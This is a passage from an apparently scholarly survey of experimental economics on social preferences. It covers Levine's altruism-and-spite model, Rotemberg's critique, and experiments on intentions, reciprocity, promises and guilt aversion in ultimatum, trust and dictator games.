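The first term does not depend on her bid. Since b is below 1, her best bid maximises p(10 − x), as a selfish buyer's would. Bidding low does not let a spiteful buyer prevent the sale or an altruist help anyone. This argument assumes that all types bid alike, so that bids reveal nothing about character. Levine shows that such equilibria exist, but not that they are the only ones.

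### Public goods and conditional cooperation

Levine also derives the lowest type who would contribute in a public goods game, given that the average type in the population is −0.21. He compares the predictions with the last round of an experiment by Mark Isaac and James Walker.

| Group size | Return per token | Lowest type who contributes | Predicted contributions | Observed contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
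| 4 | 0.3 | 1.22 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.47 | 0% | 7% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 28% | 29% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 28% | 24% |

The cutoffs in this table follow from Levine's formula. His published cutoffs are about 0.09 lower, apparently because he left out the term for the other players' average type, but both sets give the same predictions.

The model fits the group as a whole well, but not individuals. Utility is linear in money, so the model predicts that each player will contribute everything or nothing, but most contributors gave only part of their tokens. Levine suggests that people who are nearly indifferent choose at random, which is plausible here because an altruist of type 0.29 is close to the cutoff of 0.26. The experiment was also a poor match for the theory, since the same people played together repeatedly and could learn about each other. The group of four with the higher return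 produced only 12 observations, so one person's choice could shift the result by 8 percentage points.

The model does not adequately explain conditional cooperation in this game. If players choose simultaneously, the weight they put on others' payoffs depends on the average type in the population, not on how much they expect the others to contribute. Players can respond to one another's contributions only if they see them and infer the others' types from them. Even then, normal and spiteful types would never contribute in the group of four with a return of 0.75. Contributing requires an average weight of at least one ninth on the other players, and a normal player's weight is negative even if all the others are altruists. So only the 28 percent who are altruists could be conditional cooperators.

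In some other games, private types can make cooperation conditional even without λ. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) analyses a prisoner's dilemma in which players have private, non-negative fixed weights. If a player loses more by cooperating with a defector than they gain by defecting against a cooperator, a cooperative and an uncooperative equilibrium can coexist for the same population. For example, this happens if mutual cooperation pays 4 each, mutual defection pays 2 each, a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0, and everyone's weight lies between 1/4 and 2/3. Everyone then cooperates if they expect cooperation and defects if they expect defection.

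### Giving to people who cannot respond

In the dictator game, each dollar given away costs the dictator a dollar. Every type in Levine's model puts a weight below 1 on the other person's payoff, so no type gives anything. Fehr and Schmidt report that the average gift is typically between 10 and 25 percent of the sum, and that the most common choices are to give half or nothing.

Levine suggests that very altruistic people are nearly indifferent and give at random. This explanation is much less convincing for dictator games than for public goods games, because his altruists put a weight of only about 0.13 on a stranger's payoff, so each dollar they give away leaves them worse off by about 87 cents. He also notes that he knew of no dictator experiments with experienced players.

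The same limit applies to the trust game, which Levine does not analyse. The model predicts that the trustee keeps everything, even if she is certain that the investor is an altruist, just as she would with a fixed weight below one on the investor's payoff. The model can explain generosity only when the recipient gains more than the giver loses, as at the end of the centipede game.

### Are most people spiteful?

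Rotemberg (2006), in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, objects that Levine's parameters make 72 percent of people spiteful. He says that these people would pay more than 25 cents to make a stranger lose a dollar, and that 20 percent would pay more than 95 cents. These figures are too high, because when the stranger's type is unknown, the parameters imply about 22 cents for Levine's normal type and 69 cents for his spiteful type. But the objection does not depend on the exact amounts, since the parameters imply that most people would pay to hurt a stranger who has done nothing to them.

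Rotemberg argues that such spiteful people would commit a great deal of vandalism, given how limited law enforcement is. Vandals do risk punishment, though, and the experimental evidence is more persuasive. Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin found that 73 percent of their subjects would give up 100 units so that someone else could gain 400. People who do this must put a weight of at least 0.25 on a stranger's payoff, which is more than even Levine's altruists do. Almost all subjects also preferred getting 20 while the other person got 80 to both getting nothing, whereas Levine's spiteful fifth would choose nothing for both.

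Some of the evidence that Levine presents supports Rotemberg. In a public goods experiment by John Van Huyck and two co-authors, players could help or hurt one another, but very few chose to hurt. Levine notes that the game was played only once, so players could not react to spiteful play, and that groups had four members rather than two. Perhaps spite is a wish to outdo an opponent and weakens as the number of opponents grows. Levine found that dividing the spite estimates by the number of opponents was not enough to explain the result. He took this as evidence that people retaliate for reasons beyond what a move reveals about a player's character.

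He also reanalysed an experiment by Thomas Palfrey and Jeffrey Prisbrey. Each member of a group of four had one token, worth a random amount to its owner, and could keep it or contribute it. A contributed token paid the same fixed amount, 3 or 15, to every member. The table shows the share of players who contributed, by the net cost of contributing.

| Net cost of contributing | Token pays 3 to each | Token pays 15 to each |
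|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 60% |
| 3 to 4 | 18% | 67% |
| 1 to 2 | 27% | 79% |
| 0 | 88% | 86% |

Palfrey and Prisbrey concluded that people enjoy the act of giving, regardless of how much it helps others. But Levine points out that, at the same positive cost, far more people contribute when the token is worth more to the group. The figures are also evidence against his own estimates, though he does not mention this. In his model, only altruists put a positive weight on strangers' payoffs, so at most 28 percent of people should contribute even when it costs nothing, but nearly nine in ten did.

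The most direct evidence comes from a later experiment, described in *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024), in which participants chose between a payment to themselves and a payment to someone else. When their own payment was zero, choosing it only deprived the other person of money. Participants did this in about 1 percent of such choices, whereas Levine's normal and spiteful types, 72 percent of the population, would always do it.

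In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025), people chose between two divisions of money with payoffs drawn at random from 1 to 5. This design separates concern for the other person from dislike of inequality, which choices over a fixed sum cannot do. Antisocial preferences were more common than earlier studies had suggested, but most people still put a positive weight on a stranger's payoff. That weight was roughly one ninth of the weight on their own payoff, close to the 0.13 of Levine's altruistic minority.

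### Anger at insufficient altruism

Levine has to assume so much spite because provocation has only a limited effect in his model. A normal responder starts with a weight of about −0.22 on an unknown proposer's payoff. If a $7 demand convinces her that he is spiteful, the weight falls by about 0.21 to −0.43, which is just low enough to make her willing to reject. If she had started with the mild goodwill that most people show in the experiments above, the same fall would have left her weight close to zero, and she would have accepted.

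Rotemberg therefore lets feelings change abruptly, which he compares to road rage. A responder normally puts a small positive weight on the proposer's payoff. But she also has her own minimum for how altruistic others should be, and if she can tell from the proposer's offer that he falls short of it, her weight drops to −1. She will then pay up to a dollar to take a dollar from him, so she rejects any offer below half and is just willing to accept an even split.

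Proposers also differ in how altruistic they are, and more altruistic ones offer more. An offer therefore tells the responder the highest level of altruism that the proposer could have. She accepts if this is at least as high as her minimum. Suppose that the sum is $10, that offers are in whole dollars and that responders' minimums are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2. Let m be the altruism of the most altruistic proposer who offers $4. He must be indifferent between this offer, which a share m/0.2 of responders accept, and $5, which everyone accepts:

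(m/0.2) × (6 + 4m) = 5 + 5m

This gives m = 0.175, so about 88 percent of responders accept $4. No one in this population is spiteful unless provoked.

The model explains small offers less well. It predicts that more than half of responders would accept an offer of nothing, because a proposer with no spite prefers a certain $5 to any gamble that pays $10 less than half the time. The actual acceptance rate is 33 percent in one compilation of ultimatum experiments and 15 percent in another data set. To fix this, Rotemberg assumes that proposers like small gambles, and represents this by raising their payoffs to a power γ. A selfish proposer will then offer nothing if the chance of acceptance is at least (1/2)^γ, which is one quarter for γ = 2 and one eighth for γ = 3. A γ of 2 fits most of the data, but the 15 percent figure requires 3. Rotemberg concedes that the evidence on whether people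 like such gambles is mixed.

Even with γ = 1, the model could explain why so many proposers offer half only if proposers' altruism is generally higher than the minimum altruism that responders require of them. If the two had the same distribution, only about 12 percent of proposers would offer an even split, compared with 28 to 50 percent in experiments. Rotemberg finds it reasonable that generous people require less altruism from others than they have themselves.

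For the dictator game, Levine adds a fear of being found out and punished, which explains why dictators give less when they are more certain of anonymity. Fehr and Schmidt consider the addition ad hoc, and they note that a dictator who cares what others conclude about him is in a psychological game, which Levine wanted to avoid. They also doubt that the parameters for the ultimatum game would give reasonable predictions elsewhere. Levine's model is less realistic about how people treat strangers, but he tested it on more kinds of games.

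### Who rejects, and who is nice to whom

In Levine's model, the people who reject most are also the least generous. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) separates spite from morality and obtains a different pattern. It defines spite as a dislike of having less than the other person, and morality as giving weight to what would happen if others acted as you do. In its model, people reject positive offers if and only if they have some spite, but among people with only a little spite, stronger morality raises the lowest offer they accept.

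One study estimates the model with three types of people, using data from an earlier experiment. The estimated preferences predict that two of the types would reject some positive offers in the ultimatum game. One of these types gives nothing in the dictator game, while the other gives a substantial share. These rejections were not observed, and the predicted lowest acceptable offers are smaller than those in earlier studies. But if some generous people do reject low offers, a single scale from spiteful to altruistic cannot describe everyone.

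Frank Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a more flexible version of Levine's approach, in which a person's type is a list of numbers instead of a single number. The first measures unconditional altruism, the second measures how strongly the person responds to the other's altruism, and so on. In Levine's model, everyone has the same responsiveness, λ. Fehr and Schmidt, who summarise the general version, think it would be difficult to apply to complicated games.

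Levine also reports a referee's suggestion for testing whether people respond to character. Players would first act as dictators, and their opponents would learn how much they had given before playing an ultimatum game with them. Albert, Güth and colleagues (2007), in *Are we nice(r) to nice(r) people?*, ran a similar experiment. Participants donated to a charity of their choice, then played a prisoner's dilemma and a trust game where their choices could depend on how much their partner had donated. High donors cooperated mainly with other high donors and earned more than average as a result. The average donation of the partner's group made no difference.

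A positive λ implies this, since an altruist cares more about another altruist than about anyone else. But high donors may also have expected other high donors to cooperate. Someone with that expectation who wants to return cooperation, or who dislikes unequal outcomes, would cooperate with them too. To separate these explanations, an experiment has to change what a partner's action reveals about the partner without changing the action.

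## Experiments that change what a player could have intended

Experimenters can change what an action reveals about a player's intentions by changing the alternatives. A proposer who keeps 8 points out of 10 looks greedy if he could have split them evenly, but not if his only other option was to keep all 10. Experimenters can also roll dice to choose the split. The responder faces the same payoffs in every case, so if she responds differently, she must care about something besides the payoffs.

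### Models that look only at outcomes

Such experiments are needed because simpler models fit much of the same laboratory evidence. One of them is the model of inequity aversion that Fehr and Schmidt published in 1999. With two players, utility is

own payoff − α × (how far behind the player is) − β × (how far ahead)

where α is at least as large as β, so people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. A responder who would get 2 while the proposer gets 8 has a utility of 2 − 6α if she accepts and 0 if she rejects. She therefore rejects if α is above one third, whoever made the offer and whatever else he could have offered.

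In Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels's similar model from 2000, people compare their own share of the total with an equal share. The two models give mostly the same predictions for two players but not for larger groups, because Bolton and Ockenfels's players do not care how the others divide the rest. Fehr and Schmidt describe an experiment in which an onlooker with exactly a third of the money could pay to punish someone who gave too little to another player. Bolton and Ockenfels's model implies that no onlooker would do this, but roughly 60 percent did.

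Both models can fail even when intentions play no part. In *Direct Tests of Models of Social Preferences*, Cox and Sadiraj (2005) gave $10 each to a dictator and a recipient, and tripled every dollar that the dictator passed on. Any gift leaves the dictator with less than the recipient, so both models predict that dictators give nothing, but 19 of 30 gave something. Levine's model doesn't predict these gifts either, because giving requires a weight of at least one third on the recipient's payoff, and his altruists put only about 0.13 on a stranger's.

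### The same offer with different alternatives

*On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) tested the outcome models with four small ultimatum games. In each game the proposer could offer 8/2, which gave him 8 points and the responder 2. His other option was 5/5 in one game, 2/8 in another and 10/0 in a third. In the fourth game he had no real alternative to 8/2.

Outcome models predict the same rejection rate for 8/2 in all four games. The table compares the actual rates with two other predictions, derived below.

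| Alternative to 8/2 | Responders who rejected 8/2 | Sequential reciprocity | Levine's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44% | those with Y above 1/6 | 20% or more |
| 2/8 | 27% | those with Y above 1/12 | 20% or more |
| none | 18% | nobody | 20% |
| 10/0 | 9% | nobody | 20% or more |

Nicklisch and Wolff (2012) give three of these rates. The 27 percent is less certain because it comes from Knowt's *The Ultimatum Game*, a set of student notes that misstates the rate in the 10/0 game as 2 percent. It is consistent with the other three, though, since 20, 12, 8 and 4 rejections by 45 responders would give all four rates.

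Models based only on outcomes cannot explain why responders were about five times as likely to reject 8/2 when the proposer had passed up an even split as when he had passed up 10/0. But 18 percent of responders rejected 8/2 even when the proposer had no alternative, which is a problem for theories in which only intentions matter.

Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model of sequential reciprocity is a theory of this kind. Suppose the responder thinks the proposer expected her to accept. In the 5/5 game he could have given her 5 or 2, so the equitable payoff is 3.5 and his kindness is −1.5. Rejecting costs her 2. It also takes 8 from him, which is worth 8 × 1.5 × Y = 12Y to her, so she rejects if Y is above 1/6. When he has no alternative, his kindness is zero and she accepts. In the 10/0 game, 8/2 is the kinder option, so she accepts again.

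The model also puts the 5/5 and 2/8 games in the wrong order. When the alternative is 2/8, the equitable payoff is 5 and the kindness of 8/2 falls to −3, so the model predicts more rejections than in the 5/5 game. There were fewer, presumably because responders did not blame the proposer for refusing to take the small share himself. Falk and Fischbacher account for this excuse in their intention factor, which shrinks if the better offer would have left the proposer with less than the responder. In the 2/8 game it falls to ε, its value when the proposer has no choice. Their model therefore predicts the most rejections in the 5/5 game, as observed, and equal rates in the other three. The observed rates decline gradually across those three games, although each step amounts to only about four responders.

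### Levine's prediction when the proposer has no choice

A forced offer reveals nothing about the proposer's type, so in Levine's model the responder assumes that he is an average member of the population. With Levine's parameters the average type is −0.21 and λ is 0.45, so a responder of type a puts a weight of

(a − 0.45 × 0.21) / 1.45

on the proposer's payoff. Accepting 8/2 is worth 2 plus 8 times this weight, and she rejects if the weight is below −1/4.

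| Responder | Share of population | Weight | Value of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 28% | 0.13 | 3.1 |
| Normal | 52% | −0.22 | 0.3 |
| Spiteful | 20% | −0.69 | −3.5 |

Only the spiteful reject, so the predicted rejection rate is 20 percent. The observed rate was 18 percent, which is an impressive match because Levine fitted the parameters to different games in different countries. The match is also somewhat lucky, because the normal type only just accepts. If her weight were −0.26 instead of −0.22, the predicted rate would be 72 percent.

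The model can also explain why more people reject 8/2 when 5/5 is available, but not how many more. In one equilibrium, only spiteful proposers offer 8/2, and both spiteful and normal responders reject it, for a total of 72 percent. In another, everyone offers 8/2, so the offer again reveals nothing about the proposer, and 20 percent reject it.

The 10/0 game is harder for Levine's model to explain. Its spiteful responders put a weight of −0.53 even on a known altruist, so they reject 8/2 whatever the offer reveals about the proposer. They make up 20 percent of the population, so the rejection rate should be at least 20 percent, but it was 9 percent. If 45 people responded and each had a 20 percent chance of being spiteful, the chance of so few rejections would be about 4 percent. Some responders apparently reject a forced 8/2 but accept the same split from a proposer who could have taken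 everything, which a fixed spiteful type would not do.

### Standards of fairness and the wish to punish

Changing the alternatives may change how good the offer looks, as well as the responder's opinion of the proposer. When the only alternative is 10/0, 2 points may look like a good result. *Simple Heuristics in a Social Game* (Hertwig, Fischbacher and Bruhin, 2012) studies how long people take to respond in such games, and the times suggest that a substantial proportion of responders go through several considerations one after another. Such a responder may compare the offer with the alternative without forming any view about the proposer's motives.

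An experiment that Fehr and Schmidt attribute to John Kagel, Chung Kim and Donald Moser avoids this difficulty by changing only what the proposer knew. Pairs bargained over 100 chips. In one version, each chip was worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder, so an equal split of the money gave the responder 75 chips. Responders rejected unequal splits of the money much more often if they knew the proposer was aware of this difference.

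Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher also tested whether people reject offers to reduce inequality. In an ordinary game where the proposer chose between 5/5 and 8/2, 56 percent of responders rejected 8/2. In a second version, rejecting 8/2 took 2 points from each player, leaving 6/0. The gap stayed at 6 and the responder's share fell to zero, so neither outcome model predicts any rejections, but 19 percent of responders still rejected.

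Fehr and Schmidt count these rejections as evidence for models based on intentions and for models based on types. But Levine's version of the type-based model doesn't allow them, because a responder who gives up 2 points to take 2 from the proposer must put a weight below −1 on the proposer's payoff, and nobody in the model does. Sequential reciprocity fits better. Perceived kindness is still −1.5, but rejecting now hurts the proposer by only 2, so the cutoff for Y rises from 1/6 to 2/3 and fewer people should reject.

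### When chance makes the choice

In 1995, Sally Blount asked responders for the smallest share of the money they would accept from a person and from a random device. Charness and Haruvy (1999), in *Altruism, Equity, and Reciprocity in a Gift-Exchange Experiment*, report that this share averaged 29 percent when a self-interested proposer made the offer and 12 percent when a random device did.

Outcome models predict no difference between responses to random offers and to offers a person chose, and pure reciprocity models predict that people will accept anything from a random device. With Levine's parameters, the smallest acceptable share of a random offer is zero for altruists, 18 percent for normal types and 41 percent for the spiteful. The average, about 17 percent, is closer to the observed 12 percent than the other models' predictions are.

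Blount's results are less clear than these averages suggest. When a neutral third party chose the division, responders demanded about as much as they did from a self-interested proposer, even though rejecting would punish a player who had not chosen it. Her design also had flaws. In two of the three conditions, participants made decisions as both proposer and responder before learning which role would count. In one condition, the experimenters invented the proposals while participants believed that other people had made them.

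Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2000), in *Testing Theories of Fairness*, try to fix these problems by using the moonlighting game, in which players can both reward and punish. Each player starts with 12 points.

- Player A can take up to 6 points from player B or give B up to 6, and the experimenter triples whatever A gives.
- Player B can then send A up to 18 points, one for one, or spend up to 6 points on a sanction that costs A three times as much.

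In one condition A chose the move, and in the other the experimenter rolled two dice in front of B to determine it. The dice produced moves with the same frequencies as people's choices in an earlier experiment. B saw the same table of these frequencies in both conditions, so B had no reason to expect harsher moves from the dice than from a person. Each B stated a response to every possible move by A before learning the actual one. The 112 participants were students in Zurich, none of them in economics.

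| Average effect of B's response on A's payoff | A chose | Dice chose |
|---|---|---|
| A takes 6 | −8.1 | −1.4 |
| A takes 3 | −4.7 | −2.3 |
| A gives 3 | +2.6 | −0.3 |
| A gives 6 | +6.6 | +1.4 |

For each extra point that A gave, B's response became about 1.2 points more generous when A had chosen the move and 0.3 points more generous when dice had determined it. All 33 people who responded to a human choice rewarded or punished at least sometimes, but 7 of the 23 who responded to dice never did. Using dice therefore removed most of the reciprocity. Some apparently remained, but the evidence for it is weak because the 0.3 is significant only at the 10 percent level. Falk and colleagues concluded that a model needs to include both intentions and outcomes, as Falk and Fischbacher's does.

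Levine's model cannot explain the rewards in this game, for the same reason that it cannot explain gifts in the dictator game. It predicts that nobody will send A anything, but 61 percent of those who faced a human A did.

The reciprocity models also have trouble explaining the punishments. Their utility functions are linear, so they predict that someone willing to spend one point on a sanction will normally spend all six, which costs A 18. But the median sanction cost A 3 points if A had taken one or two, 6 if A had taken three or four, and 9 if A had taken five or six. Nicklisch and Wolff tested this all-or-nothing prediction with a modified ultimatum game, and most of their participants did not behave that way.

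The moonlighting game also shows whether the same people reward and punish. When A chose, 40 percent did both, 21 percent only rewarded and 15 percent only punished. The remaining quarter followed no systematic pattern. *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game* (2012) reports experiments in which people who rejected unfair offers were no more likely than others to return trust. Neither Rabin's model nor Levine's predicts this, because each uses one mechanism for both reward and punishment. The participants' explanations suggest that they rejected offers to avoid accepting an inferior status.

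### Weaker evidence that people reward good intentions

Most of the evidence above concerns punishment. For rewards, results differ much more from one experiment to another.

An experiment by Kevin McCabe, Mary Rigdon and Vernon Smith provides the clearest support for reciprocity from a trust game. Two thirds of second movers responded kindly when the first mover had chosen to trust them, but only one third did when the first mover had no choice. Pure reciprocity explains the difference, but not why a third responded kindly when they had received no kindness to return.

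James Cox measured the same thing by comparing a trust game with a dictator game. In the dictator game, the experimenter gave each pair the amounts that a pair in the trust game had after the investor's move. Trustees who got their money from an investor sent back about a third more than those who got it from the experimenter. By this measure, reciprocity accounts for about a quarter of what trustees return, and concern about outcomes accounts for the rest.

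Gary Charness obtained a weaker result in a wage experiment at Berkeley with 122 participants. A worker received a wage w and chose an effort level e between 0.1 and 1. The employer earned (120 − w) × e, and the worker earned w − 20 minus the cost of effort. Depending on the session, the employer set the wage, a bingo cage draw set it, or the experimenter fixed it in advance. Workers put in more effort at higher wages even if the wage was random. When employers set the wage, effort was slightly lower at low wages than when they did not, and no higher at high wages. Workers seem to have punished stinginess a little, but they did not reward generosity.

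The effect of random wages is evidence against a fixed weight on the employer's payoff. Raising effort from 0.1 to 0.2 costs the worker 1 and gives the employer 7 at a wage of 50, but only 3 at a wage of 90. A worker with a weight of 0.2 would make the extra effort only at the lower wage, so a fixed-weight altruist works less hard as the wage rises. Levine's model makes the same prediction for random wages, since they reveal nothing about the employer. An aversion to unequal payoffs explains why effort instead rises. Charness and Haruvy fitted a combined model to these data and found significant roles for altruism, concern about the distribution of payoffs and reciprocity.

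The strongest evidence that people do not reward intentions comes from Bolton, Jordi Brandts and Ockenfels. A first mover could give up 100 units to raise a second mover's payoff by 400, and the second mover could then reward the first at a cost. In a control condition where the first mover could not make the kind choice, second movers gave slightly more, though the difference was not significant.

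Falk and colleagues suggest two reasons why such experiments might miss a real effect of intentions. Rewards increased the total payoff in both the wage experiment and the one by Bolton and colleagues, so people who like to increase the total would have given generously whatever the first mover did. First movers could also be more or less kind but could not hurt anyone, so their intentions may not have been very noticeable. In the moonlighting game, where rewards do not increase the total and A can steal, intentions mattered a great deal. However, few interactions outside the laboratory offer such a clear choice between giving and stealing.

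### Charness and Rabin's simple games

Charness and Rabin (2000), in *Social Preferences*, argue that standard games are bad for comparing these models, because each game brings several motives into play at once. They ran 29 very simple games with 467 participants. In one set, player B chose between two outcomes:

- A gets 750 and B gets 375.
- A gets 400 and B gets 400.

The first outcome costs B only 25 and gives A another 350. The games differed in whether A had given up another outcome to let B choose.

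| What A gave up | B's who chose 750 for A and 375 for themselves |
|---|---|
| Nothing, since A had no move | about 50% |
| 800 for A and 0 for B | 38% |
| 550 each | about 10% |

Inequality aversion predicts that nobody will choose the option that gives A 750, because it lowers B's own payoff and puts B behind. Half of the participants chose it when A had done nothing, which Rabin's 1993 model also cannot explain without adding unconditional altruism. B was less likely to help when A had given up 800 to let B choose, even though that is clearly kind. When A had passed up 550 for each player, B hardly ever helped.

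Charness and Rabin call this last effect concern withdrawal. Their participants mostly started out willing to help, and stopped when the other person showed no willingness to do the same. This suggests that a belief-based model should start with goodwill and reduce it after bad treatment, whereas in Rabin's original model goodwill starts at zero and can rise or fall.

Kindness did have one clear effect. When B could give A 750 instead of 400 at no cost, 31 percent refused if A had made no earlier choice, but only 6 percent refused if A had just passed up the chance to take 750 and leave B nothing. Gratitude overcame the dislike of being behind when helping A was free, but it did not make people more willing to pay to help.

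Another of the games supports Rotemberg's objection that Levine's parameters make too many people spiteful. B chose between 800 for A with 200 for B and nothing for both, and A had no move. Under Levine's parameters, the spiteful 20 percent should choose nothing for both, as with the forced 8/2 offer, but none of the 36 participants did. If one person in five were spiteful, the chance of this result would be about one in three thousand. Even when A had rejected an even split, only 6 of 58 (10 percent) chose nothing for both, compared with 44 percent in the small ultimatum games.

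The close match between Levine's 20 percent and the 18 percent of Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher is therefore not a reliable measure of how many people are spiteful. The payoffs and the absence of choice were the same in the two experiments, so the difference must come from who took part or how the experimenters presented the game. Rejecting an offer may seem more natural than picking an outcome that gives everyone nothing. Charness and Rabin were surprised by how little punishment they saw, and warn against extrapolating from it, since their surveys about hypothetical games showed more.

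### Testing sequential reciprocity directly

In all these experiments, researchers change the situation and infer what people thought about it. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model is more specific, because how kind an action is depends on what the person who took it expected in return. To test the model using a worker's response to a high wage, one therefore also has to know what she thinks the firm expected.

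Geert Dhaene and Jan Bouckaert (2010) asked people for their first- and second-order beliefs in a prisoner's dilemma played in turns and a small ultimatum game. Choices and beliefs were largely consistent with the model, particularly among second movers. The test is fairly lenient because each person can have any non-negative value of Y. A single choice contradicts the model only if someone gives up money to help a person they regard as unkind or neutral, or to hurt a person they regard as kind or neutral.

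Vittorio Pelligra's (2011) results are harder for the model to accommodate. He varied what the first mover in a trust game gave up by trusting, so that trusting was kind in some versions and unkind in others. According to the model, second movers should return less when trusting is unkind. They were equally trustworthy in every version, which suggests that something other than reciprocity had more influence on them in this game.

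## Experiments that measure or change beliefs

Data from outside the laboratory rarely include what a taxi driver expects as a tip or what his passenger thinks he expects. In a laboratory, experimenters can ask players what they believe and can also change those beliefs. They have mostly done this to test guilt aversion, a dislike of giving others less than one believes they expected. Guilt-averse people should give more when they think others expect more.

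Experimenters have three main methods, each with a weakness:

- They ask players to guess what others will do, or what others have guessed, and pay for accuracy. If generous players turn out to think that others expect a lot, it remains unclear whether the belief caused the generosity.
- They show a player what their partner guessed. To keep the guesses honest, they usually don't tell the partner that anyone will see them. A player who learns this may wonder what else the experimenters are hiding.
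- They change something that should affect beliefs, such as whether the partner has received a promise. The change may also affect behaviour in other ways.

Some economists object to the whole approach because they think only choices are observable. Battigalli and Dufwenberg reply that this ignores introspection and people's ability to report their thoughts, though they admit that beliefs are hard to measure well.

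### Promises and trust

Martin Dufwenberg and Uri Gneezy published the first test of this kind in 2000. A first mover could take a sum of money or leave it. If the first mover left it, a second mover divided a larger sum between the two of them. Second movers who thought the first mover expected more from them gave more.

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, asked whether guilt could explain why people keep promises. In their experiment, an investor either stays out, which pays both players $5, or joins. If the investor joins, the trustee can keep $14 and leave the investor nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that pays the investor $12 with probability 5/6 and nothing otherwise. Rolling costs the trustee $4 and gives the investor $10 on average. An investor who ends up with nothing never learns whether the trustee rolled.

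Suppose the trustee thinks the investor expected them to roll with probability τ. A trustee who doesn't roll then believes the investor gets 10τ dollars less than expected. If guilt lowers the trustee's utility by θ for each dollar of that shortfall, rolling is better when θτ is at least 0.4.

In some sessions one player could first send the other a handwritten message. After everyone had chosen, investors guessed what percentage of trustees had rolled, and trustees guessed the average guess of the investors who had joined. A guess within five percentage points earned $5. The last two columns show the trustees' guesses.

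| Payoff from staying out | Who could write | Investors who joined | Trustees who rolled | Guess of those who rolled | Guess of those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | nobody | 56% | 44% | 54 | 40 |
| $5 | trustee | 74% | 67% | 73 | 45 |
| $5 | investor | 67% | 39% | 70 | 50 |
| $7 | nobody | 23% | 25% | 69 | 42 |
| $7 | trustee | 47% | 49% | 67 | 37 |

In all five treatments, trustees who rolled gave higher guesses than those who did not, as guilt aversion predicts. Messages from trustees raised both trust and rolling, mostly through promises, while messages from investors had little effect. Across the two treatments in which trustees could write, 79 percent of those who promised to roll did so, compared with 33 percent of those who made no promise.

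Some of this difference is probably due to self-selection, because people who already intend to roll have more reason to promise it. When staying out paid $7, only 16 percent of trustees rolled if they could have promised but didn't, compared with 25 percent when nobody could write. But selection cannot explain why the overall rate doubled.

It is less clear that promises worked through beliefs. Trustees who promised guessed only about 8 points higher than those who did not. In Charness and Dufwenberg's regression, a one-point higher guess raises the chance of rolling by at most about 1.1 percentage points. Beliefs would then explain about 9 points of the 46-point difference in rolling between the two groups. The true share may be larger, because trustees guessed the average belief of all investors, not the belief of the one who had read their promise.

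Charness and Dufwenberg considered another explanation, that people dislike lying. They compared trustees who could write with trustees whose investors could write, holding guesses constant, and found no statistically significant difference in how often they rolled. Their estimates are imprecise, however, and the averages suggest that something besides beliefs mattered. The average guess was 64 among trustees who could write and 58 among those whose investors could, but 67 percent of the first group rolled and only 39 percent of the second.

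### Keeping a promise or meeting an expectation

A promise normally both creates an obligation and raises an expectation. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the two by switching partners. At Jena, 192 students played eight rounds, each with someone new. Two players exchanged short messages, and then a random draw made one of them the dictator, who faced the trustee's choice above, in euros instead of dollars. In half the pairs, the dictator got a different recipient before choosing. Dictators knew about the switch and could read the new recipient's earlier messages. Recipients did not know whether a switch had taken place, so their expectations could not depend on it.

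Vanberg measured beliefs with a menu of bets. A recipient who chose "certainly roll" earned €0.65 if the dictator rolled and €0.15 if not. "Probably roll" paid €0.60 or €0.35, and "unsure" paid €0.50 either way. Someone who thinks the chance of rolling is 70 percent expects €0.525 from "probably" and €0.50 from each of the other two, so the bet that matches their belief earns the most on average. Dictators earned €0.50 for correctly guessing which bet their recipient had picked. Vanberg converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1.

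| Dictators who had promised to roll | Rolled | Average second-order belief |
|---|---|---|
| Facing the person they had promised | 73% | 0.80 |
| Facing someone whom another player had promised | 54% | 0.76 |
| Facing someone who had received no promise | 52% | 0.62 |

Some dictators were switched to a recipient who had received a promise from another player. They knew that this recipient expected nearly as much as their own partner would have, but they were much less likely to roll. Vanberg concluded that people want to keep their word for its own sake. This part of the result is strong because beliefs hardly differ between the first two rows.

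The last two rows test guilt aversion directly, since chance determined whether a switched recipient had received a promise. Expectations were clearly higher after a promise, but the rate of rolling was not. This is weak evidence against guilt aversion, because the experiment could easily have missed an effect of the size that guilt would produce. In one of Vanberg's regressions, moving from 0 to 1 on the belief scale is associated with a 43-point rise in the probability of rolling. Even if that relationship were entirely causal, a belief gap of 0.14 would raise the probability by only about 6 points. The observed difference was 2 points, with a standard error of about 8.

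*Promises and Partner-Switch* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa, 2020) argues that Vanberg tested informal agreements rather than promises. Both players in each of his pairs could promise to roll before learning who would be the dictator, so a dictator who broke her promise was often also breaking a mutual agreement. In the earlier experiment, a trustee made a promise without asking for one in return.

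Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, found direct evidence that expectations matter to people who have made promises. When they varied what promisors thought promisees expected, promisors' behaviour changed significantly. This is consistent with Vanberg's result if people feel responsible mainly for expectations they raised themselves. Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe the debate as unresolved, with some experiments favouring guilt and others a commitment to one's word.

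### People who assume that others think like them

Most evidence for guilt aversion is a correlation like the one in Charness and Dufwenberg's table, but that correlation could arise without guilt. Some trustees may roll because they are altruistic. If they assume that most people are like them, and that investors know this, they will also guess that investors expect a lot of rolling. Their choice then shapes their belief, not the reverse. Psychologists call the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's own views the false consensus effect.

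Vanberg points out, following Robyn Dawes, that the false consensus effect can be rational. Suppose that either three quarters or one quarter of people are inclined to roll, with equal probability. Someone inclined to roll should then think the first case three times as likely as the second. She should expect 62.5 percent of others to roll, while someone not so inclined should expect 37.5 percent. If both assume that investors know the true share, their guesses about investors' guesses will differ by 25 points. The differences in Charness and Dufwenberg's table range from about 15 to 30 points.

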